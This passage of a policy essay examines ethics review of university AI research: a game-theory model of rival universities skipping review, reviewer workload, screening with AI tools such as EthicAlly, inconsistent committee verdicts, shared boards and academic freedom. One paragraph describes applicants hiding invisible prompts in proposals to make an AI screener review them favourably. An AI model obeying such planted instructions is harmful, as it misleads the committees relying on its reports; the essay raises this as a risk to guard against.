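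Public money can meet some of these needs. A US pilot programme for a national AI research resource supported about 900 teams of researchers and educators in two and a half years, and NSF awarded $35 million in September 2026 for a centre to run its permanent successor. But Allen and Taufer point out that researchers at the most research-intensive universities have made up about 71% of the users of national computing resources. A poorer university may still find it easier to get support from a company.

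Refusing the money also does not necessarily stop the research, since the company can hire the professor and do the work itself. This is a good argument for accepting some sponsored projects on condition of review, but a weak one for accepting them all, because the company may not easily replace a university's students, laboratories and reputation.

### Two universities competing for one project

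Competition can discourage review even when review would benefit every university. In a hypothetical example, two universities want the same sponsored project, which is worth 100 to the winner. Without review, the winner expects to lose 10 through accidents, legal claims and damage to its reputation. Review reduces the expected loss to 2 but costs 3 in staff time and delay. The project is therefore worth 90 without review and 95 with it.

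If both universities have the same review policy, each has a 50% chance of winning the project. If only one insists on review, the sponsor tends to choose the other, which is faster, and the first university's chance falls to 30%. Each university's expected value is its chance of winning multiplied by the value of the project.

| | University B skips review | University B reviews |
|---|---|---|
| **University A skips review** | A: 45; B: 45 | A: 63; B: 28.5 |
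| **University A reviews** | A: 28.5; B: 63 | A: 47.5; B: 47.5 |

If B skips review, A gets 45 by skipping it too and 28.5 by reviewing. If B reviews, A gets 63 by skipping and 47.5 by reviewing. A does better by skipping review whatever B does, and the same is true of B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both skip review and get 45 each, although each would get 47.5 if both reviewed.

A promise between the universities would not solve the problem, because either could gain 15.5 by breaking it. A common funder could solve it by requiring whichever university wins to accept review. Neither could then gain an advantage by skipping review, and each would have a 50% chance of a project worth 95. The rule would work only if it covered both universities and all the money for the project. If B could get the same money from a company without review, the problem would return.

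#### When would voluntary review hold?

Let *p* be the chance that a university wins when it alone reviews. If both universities already review, one that stops would get 90 × (1 − *p*) instead of 47.5, so it has no reason to stop if *p* is at least 47.2%. If neither reviews, one that starts would get 95 × *p* instead of 45, so it has a reason to start only if *p* is at least 47.4%. Voluntary review therefore holds only if *p* is at least about 47%. If a sponsor's preference for the faster university reduced *p* from 50% to even 46%, each university would have a reason to stop reviewing.

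Cutting the cost of review from 3 to 1.5 would help little, because the necessary chance would still be between 46% and 47%. Faster review could help more if delay is what deters the sponsor, because it would raise *p* itself.

Universities would also be more willing to review projects if they expected larger losses without review. With *p* at 30%, a university would keep reviewing alongside its rival if that expected loss were at least about 32, and would start reviewing alone if it were at least 43. Between those values, neither university would start alone, but both would keep a promise to review together. A law that made universities pay for more of the damage their projects cause could raise the expected loss to these levels.

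#### What the model omits

The expected loss of 10 includes only the university's own losses. If an unreviewed agent also does 20 worth of damage to strangers, the universities' calculation stays the same, but the case for a common rule becomes much stronger. The model also assumes that review works. If review reduced the expected loss only from 10 to 8, a project would be worth 89 with review and 90 without it, and the universities would be right, on financial grounds, to skip it.

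The benefit of review also depends on when universities pay for it. In this example, only the university the sponsor chooses pays for a review. If both universities had to pay before the sponsor chose, each would expect a payoff of 46 when both reviewed, just 1 more than when neither did. Stanford limits spending on reviews of unsuccessful proposals by judging merit first.

Real universities also have more than one rival, compete repeatedly and differ in quality. Repeated competition could support a voluntary agreement, since a university that broke it might lose its rivals' cooperation next time. A very strong university may be able to insist on review because the sponsor has no good alternative. A professor who wins a project may not bear the consequences of an accident, and so may oppose review even when the university would gain from it.

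The result depends most on the assumption that sponsors avoid universities that review. A sponsor that has just had a scandal might prefer a university that reviews, especially if it shares the ESR researchers' belief that review makes public criticism less likely. If that preference gave the only university that reviews a better than 50% chance of winning the sponsor, both universities would choose review without a rule requiring it.

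## What makes review hard to run well?

Even when a university and its sponsors agree to have AI projects reviewed, the university still needs people to read the proposals. In the ESR's first round of seed grants, two panelists read each of the 35 proposals. The panel had about 15 members, so each read fewer than five on average. At that load, a university with 1,000 proposals a year would need about 430 panelists.

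Reading proposals is only part of the work. Ten of the 35 seed teams had to respond to the panel, and the chairs handled the correspondence. At the same rate, 1,000 proposals would lead to about 290 such exchanges.

English medical ethics committees also need many people. *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (Trace and Kolstoe, 2017) describes committees of up to 18 members that meet once a month and consider about six studies in four hours. At that rate, one committee can review about 72 studies a year, and 1,000 studies would take 14 committees with up to 250 members in total.

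### Staff, sorting and shared boards

Bernstein and colleagues suggest that staff, postdoctoral researchers or graduate students could sort the proposals before faculty read them. They estimate that this would roughly halve the number faculty have to read, because many projects carry little risk. A university with 1,000 proposals would still need about 215 faculty panelists. Stanford has also put staff on the panel itself, and its *ethics society review* page lists two for 2021–2022.

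The estimate comes from the designers' experience, not from a test. By their own figures, panelists raised new issues even in most of the seed projects that passed without a response, so a project that looks safe enough to skip faculty review may still have problems its researchers missed. A graduate student may also hesitate to flag the work of a professor who could later affect their career.

Stanford HAI recommends that NSF add one or two people to the panels that already judge scientific merit, and call in extra reviewers for unusual projects. This would avoid a second round of meetings, but the added members could easily be outvoted if the panel weighed merit and harm together.

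Sorting projects by risk works only if people agree on which ones are risky, and they often don't. They disagree even about research that uses only existing data, which is the human-subjects research most like ordinary machine learning. In *Case study on communicating with research ethics committees about minimizing risk* (2024), ethics board experts disagreed fundamentally about the dangers of such research. One commented that some institutions might see more than minimal risk in a study of sensitive, identifiable records, while others would not. An AI project could go to the full panel at one university and be approved without being read at another. Factual questions, such as whether an agent will have internet access, leave less room for disagreement.

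A small university could also share a board with its neighbours, much as Chinese organisations can use service centres. The Ludwig Boltzmann Gesellschaft, an Austrian research organisation, accepts applications from some outside researchers without their own committee. The service soon became popular, and concern about its growing workload led to the AI assistant *EthicAlly*. Sharing a board gives more researchers access to review, but it doesn't remove the work of reading their proposals.

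Institutions may also disagree about what to share. In the survey *Ethics review of multi-centre trials in India* (2026), 21% of researchers and 31% of ethics committee members wanted to keep separate reviews at every site, while 22% of researchers and 16% of committee members supported regional or national committees. The rest preferred other arrangements, such as a joint review or one designated committee.

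### Can AI do some of the screening?

A researcher can paste a proposal into *EthicAlly* and receive a report on its ethical problems within about a minute, with a risk score from 1 to 5. The 2025 prototype uses Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. For the first test, another AI model wrote 25 fictional social science proposals, each with a particular problem. In one, a hospital consultant planned to interview his own patients on the ward, and they might have found it hard to refuse.

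The tool identified the intended problem in 24 of the 25 cases. It missed the problem in a scheme to encourage homeless people to take jobs, which the developer saw as an attempt to make them conform. The developer conceded that many human reviewers would also have considered the scheme harmless.

This result is promising, but the test was easy. Each test proposal contained one planted problem, while real proposals may contain several or none, so the test cannot measure how often the tool would raise false alarms about sound projects. The test also covered social science research on people, so it is no evidence that AI can notice a badly designed reward for a network agent.

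AI products vary in how well they perform in ethics review. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Quality Control in Research Ethics Review* compared three of them on six clinical trial applications. Reviewers who did not know which product had written an answer rated 78% of Claude's answers "very good", compared with 57% of ChatGPT's and 45% of Copilot's. Specialised tools are not necessarily better. *Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review* (2026) cites a preliminary study of 42 AI tools for ethics board work. Only four had specific training for that work, and only five could describe what a board does, what research it reviews and what consent normally requires.

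Even a good AI model may give different answers when it reads the same proposal twice, and committee members may think less carefully if they believe the software has done the difficult part. Applicants can also try to manipulate the model with hidden prompts, which are invisible instructions in a proposal to review it favourably. An AI laboratory would know how to write these, and *Aligning U.S. IRBs with Emerging EU AI Research Standards* (techinhsr) reports that EU guidelines warn funders about them.

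The safest rule would let the software refer projects to a human reviewer but never exempt them from human review. This would catch some oversights but save much less labour.

### Predicting what others will do

Reviewers who assess harm to society have to predict how other people will use the results. Stanford HAI finds it more productive to consider a technology in a specific setting than by itself. When one team proposed an AI tool for diagnosing certain cancers, the discussion turned to whether insurers could use it to refuse claims. Researchers working on a tool that helps teachers adapt lessons considered whether it would disadvantage teachers with little technical experience.

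Predictions about how insurers or schools would use a piece of research are plausible because people know how those institutions work. Basic research often isn't tied to a particular setting. If a group found a faster way to train any neural network, a panel could list hundreds of good and bad uses without knowing which would matter. Reviewing the work again when someone proposes an application or a release would make more sense than demanding a forecast at the start.

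Nobody appears to have checked how many of the ESR's predicted harms occurred, although its first projects are now about six years old. Bernstein and colleagues expect the panel to miss some harms. They suggest that if, for example, a healthcare algorithm passed review and later turned out to be racially biased, the panel could publicly acknowledge the problem and consider how to do better.

It is also hard to measure whether ethics review prevents harm. *Institutional Review Board Assessment* points out that a fair comparison would need participants who faced the risks of research without any review, which would be very difficult or impossible to arrange. The effect of review is easier to study in AI research without human participants, because most of that research already goes unreviewed. A university could introduce review in some departments before others and compare their projects.

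### Different verdicts on the same proposal

Several British exercises have tested whether ethics committees agree. In *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial* (2016), Gale, Hyde and Modi sent the same application to 12 committees whose members did not know about the other submissions. Trace and Kolstoe analysed the minutes of those meetings and of two official exercises in which many committees reviewed the same study.

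They also calculated a consistency score for each committee, which was the fraction of the topics it discussed that more than half of the committees discussed. A committee that raised only these widely shared topics would score 1.

| Proposed study | Committees | Opinions | Average consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese herbal medicine for recurrent urinary infections | 15 | 9 provisional, 6 unfavourable | 0.23 |
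| Sleep boxes for babies who share a bed with a parent | 20 | 15 provisional, 5 unfavourable | 0.35 |
| Feeding premature babies during blood transfusions | 12 | 9 favourable, 3 unfavourable | 0.32 |

The low scores mean that most of what a typical committee discussed came up in only a minority of the others. In the herbal medicine exercise, the committees raised 130 topics between them, but only eight of these came up in more than half the committees. It was not clear from the minutes why some committees refused the study while others asked for changes.

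In the two official exercises, committees could not question the researchers, who might have answered some of their concerns. The trial with premature babies was closer to a real review because the researchers attended meetings, took calls and replied in writing. The three committees that refused the trial did so because it would enrol babies unless their parents objected, which they did not consider valid consent. A team that applied to only one of the committees that reviewed the trial would have had a one in four chance of refusal. But only 27 of the 88 committees invited had agreed to take part, so this may not be the rate for British committees in general.

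Clearer guidance does not always produce agreement, though it might settle a dispute about one rule. *Methodological challenges in European ethics approvals for a genetic epidemiology study* found that institutions in Italy and Israel reached different decisions on the same study even though both countries had national guidance.

AI panels will probably disagree more often than medical committees, because they have no comparable guidance on dual use or unintended goals. Bernstein and colleagues think different members of their panel would be similarly concerned about a proposal, but they have not tested whether members would raise the same objections. A university could test this by sending ten proposals a year to a second pair of readers. This would add only 20 readings, about the normal load of four panelists.

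### Who checks the commitments?

The annual update that the ESR's designers planned would mainly show whether a project had changed enough to need another conversation. This is useful, but the researchers would report it themselves, after receiving at least some of the money. A funder could keep more influence by holding back the last payment until someone has checked whether the researchers kept their commitments.

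Some promises are easier to check than others. The stress-sensor team promised to explain the privacy features in its papers, and anyone can read them to see whether it did. An auditor would have to ask about the remote-sensing team's other projects to find out whether it worked only on sustainability. Nobody can check a promise to "take privacy seriously", so a panel should ask for something more specific before it approves the project.

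Audits also need staff. If a university started 1,000 projects a year and each lasted three years, 3,000 would be running at once. Auditing even one in 20 each year would mean 150 audits. The auditors would also need the power to act on what they found, which the Zurich committee lacked.

### What can reviewers see?

A sponsor may agree to let a panel examine its model but object to members who consult for its competitors. A regional board could make this worse by bringing together people whose universities have rival sponsors. As a compromise, two or three members without competing ties could inspect the model, on the company's own machines if necessary. They would then tell the rest of the panel what they tested and what they were not allowed to see.

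Screening proposals with AI also raises concerns about confidentiality and conflicts of interest. *EthicAlly* sends each proposal to Anthropic's model. Its form states that Anthropic does not keep the data, and asks applicants to confirm that they have removed participants' personal information. Another AI company might still refuse to let a competitor's system read its plans. If Anthropic sponsored a project, its model would be screening work in which the company had an interest.

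Secrecy also makes it harder for panels to learn from one another. A detailed account of why a panel refused a project could help other panels reach consistent decisions, but it might reveal what the sponsor was building. In the official English exercises, the organisers got researchers' permission before circulating real applications. AI panels could do the same, although a sponsor might refuse.

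### One review for several universities

A recent trial of AI in teaching shows how universities can share a review of human-subjects research. For *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) asked instructors to design AI tools for their own courses. About 7,200 students took part, and the tools improved exam results by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The researchers also worked with Google on a platform for building the tools.

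The University of Michigan's ethics board reviewed the trial for its own university and ten others, which had agreed to rely on its decision. The remaining eight, including universities in Hong Kong and India, carried out their own reviews, so nine boards covered 19 universities. American rules did not require any of this sharing, because the trial had no federal funding.

Institutions can save a lot of time by sharing ethics reviews. *IRB challenges in multisite studies* cites an estimated delay of six to eight months for one national study that needed many approvals. Still, many institutions insist on their own review. *Challenges in institutional ethical review process and approval* (2024) reports that, of 67 clinical sites mainly in lower- and middle-income countries, only 12 accepted another institution's approval without a local review.

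Michigan's board could act for other American universities partly because they share a definition of human-subjects research. The universities have no shared definition of harm to society or of alignment risk. If they agreed on one, harm to society might be easier to review jointly than harm to participants, because students differ between campuses, while someone who downloads a dangerous model can do the same damage whichever university released it.

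Alignment review would be harder to centralise because containment depends on each university's computers. If three universities ran the agent project together, one panel could judge the reward, the tests and the release, but someone at each university would have to check what the agent could reach. The teaching trial also combined a central rule with local checks. Its ethics protocol required instructors to test their tools carefully before students used them. One instructor found that a tool's answers were not accurate enough and, with no time to improve them, did not introduce the tool.

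If a shared panel overlooks a danger, every partner overlooks it. The partners may also be tempted to choose the most lenient panel available, though they could reduce that temptation by agreeing on a panel before they choose a project.

A shared human-subjects review also doesn't settle wider social questions. In interviews, some instructors in the teaching trial said students were relying less on human help, and one reported fewer emails and office-hour visits. In a social review, reviewers could ask whether universities would use such tools as a reason to hire fewer teaching assistants, a long-term effect that the ethics board isn't responsible for assessing.

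### Academic freedom

Some researchers would object to a panel's power over their work even if it had enough reviewers and made consistent decisions. Critics use the term "ethics creep" for the expansion of ethics committees' reach from medical experiments to interviews, surveys and observation, where the dangers are usually much smaller. *EthicAlly* recounts that researchers have complained since the 1960s about rigid consent rules, reviewers who do not understand their methods, and paperwork that replaces ethical thought. The expansion continued despite these complaints, and many journals and funders now require review even where institutions do not.

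*Clinical governance and research ethics as barriers* (2008) cites a pilot study of a leaflet to help older people get more out of visits to their doctor. The pilot needed ethical review in Belgium, Slovenia and Britain, but not in Austria, France, Germany or Switzerland. The paper's British researchers had struggled with several committees over their own low-risk study. They felt unable to complain about their treatment because doing so might have put the project at risk.

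A committee that protects participants has no reason to examine a study without any, but a panel that reviews harm to society could extend its review to almost any project, because almost any useful discovery could harm someone. The panel must also decide which consequences count as harm, and on subjects such as policing or immigration that is partly a political judgement. It might refuse a project because the work is dangerous or because its members dislike what the work might show, and the applicant may be unable to tell which. Other researchers would then avoid the subject without any panel refusing them. Nobody could know which discoveries the public had lost as a result.

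The ESR's first year gives this worry some support. Panelists debated whether faults in a project's methods counted as ethical faults, and in six of the 35 seed projects they raised matters that belonged to the ordinary ethics committee. Researchers in fields including elections and sustainability expressed interest as the designers began to extend the procedure beyond AI. But the panel eventually recommended every project, so there is no sign that it blocked harmless work.

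Bernstein and colleagues reply that researchers remain free to pursue their work with other funding. This is a good answer for a single funder at one university. Funders often turn down sound proposals, and a rejected applicant can still study the subject. Academic freedom protects a researcher's choice of questions and conclusions, but it does not entitle anyone to a particular funder's money.

The reply weakens as more funders adopt the same condition. Bernstein and colleagues hope that procedures like theirs will become widespread, and acknowledge that they would then have to consider the consequences. They also note that the American system of ethics boards arose from a condition on public funding.

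The reply fails when no other funding is available. A group that needs hundreds of graphics processors can't work without funding the way a philosopher writing a book can. If only a company will pay, the researcher escapes the panel by accepting a sponsor with commercial interests, so their academic freedom is still limited. The reply also doesn't defend a national rule like China's, which applies regardless of who funds the research.

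The academic-freedom objection is much weaker against containment rules than against a panel that refuses research because of its possible effects on society. No researcher has a right to damage other people's computers, whoever funds the work. A university that requires a group to run an agent on an isolated computer restricts how the group works but leaves it free to study the same question.

One engineer interviewed about the ESR thought a panel should be able to stop research if it could show that people were being harmed, but not merely because of what a technology might become. This rule would protect controversial subjects, but it would also prevent a panel from stopping the release of a dangerous agent, because the harm would begin only after strangers had copied the weights. A better rule would let a panel refuse a project only for a specific, serious and foreseeable harm. The panel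 would also have to publish its reasons and allow outside appeals, both of which a national system needs too.

Bernstein and colleagues recommend that panels publish the principles they use, but admit that they have not settled how much mitigation is enough. Without a standard, researchers cannot know in advance what a panel will require, and a panel that wants to block an unpopular project can always ask for more mitigation.
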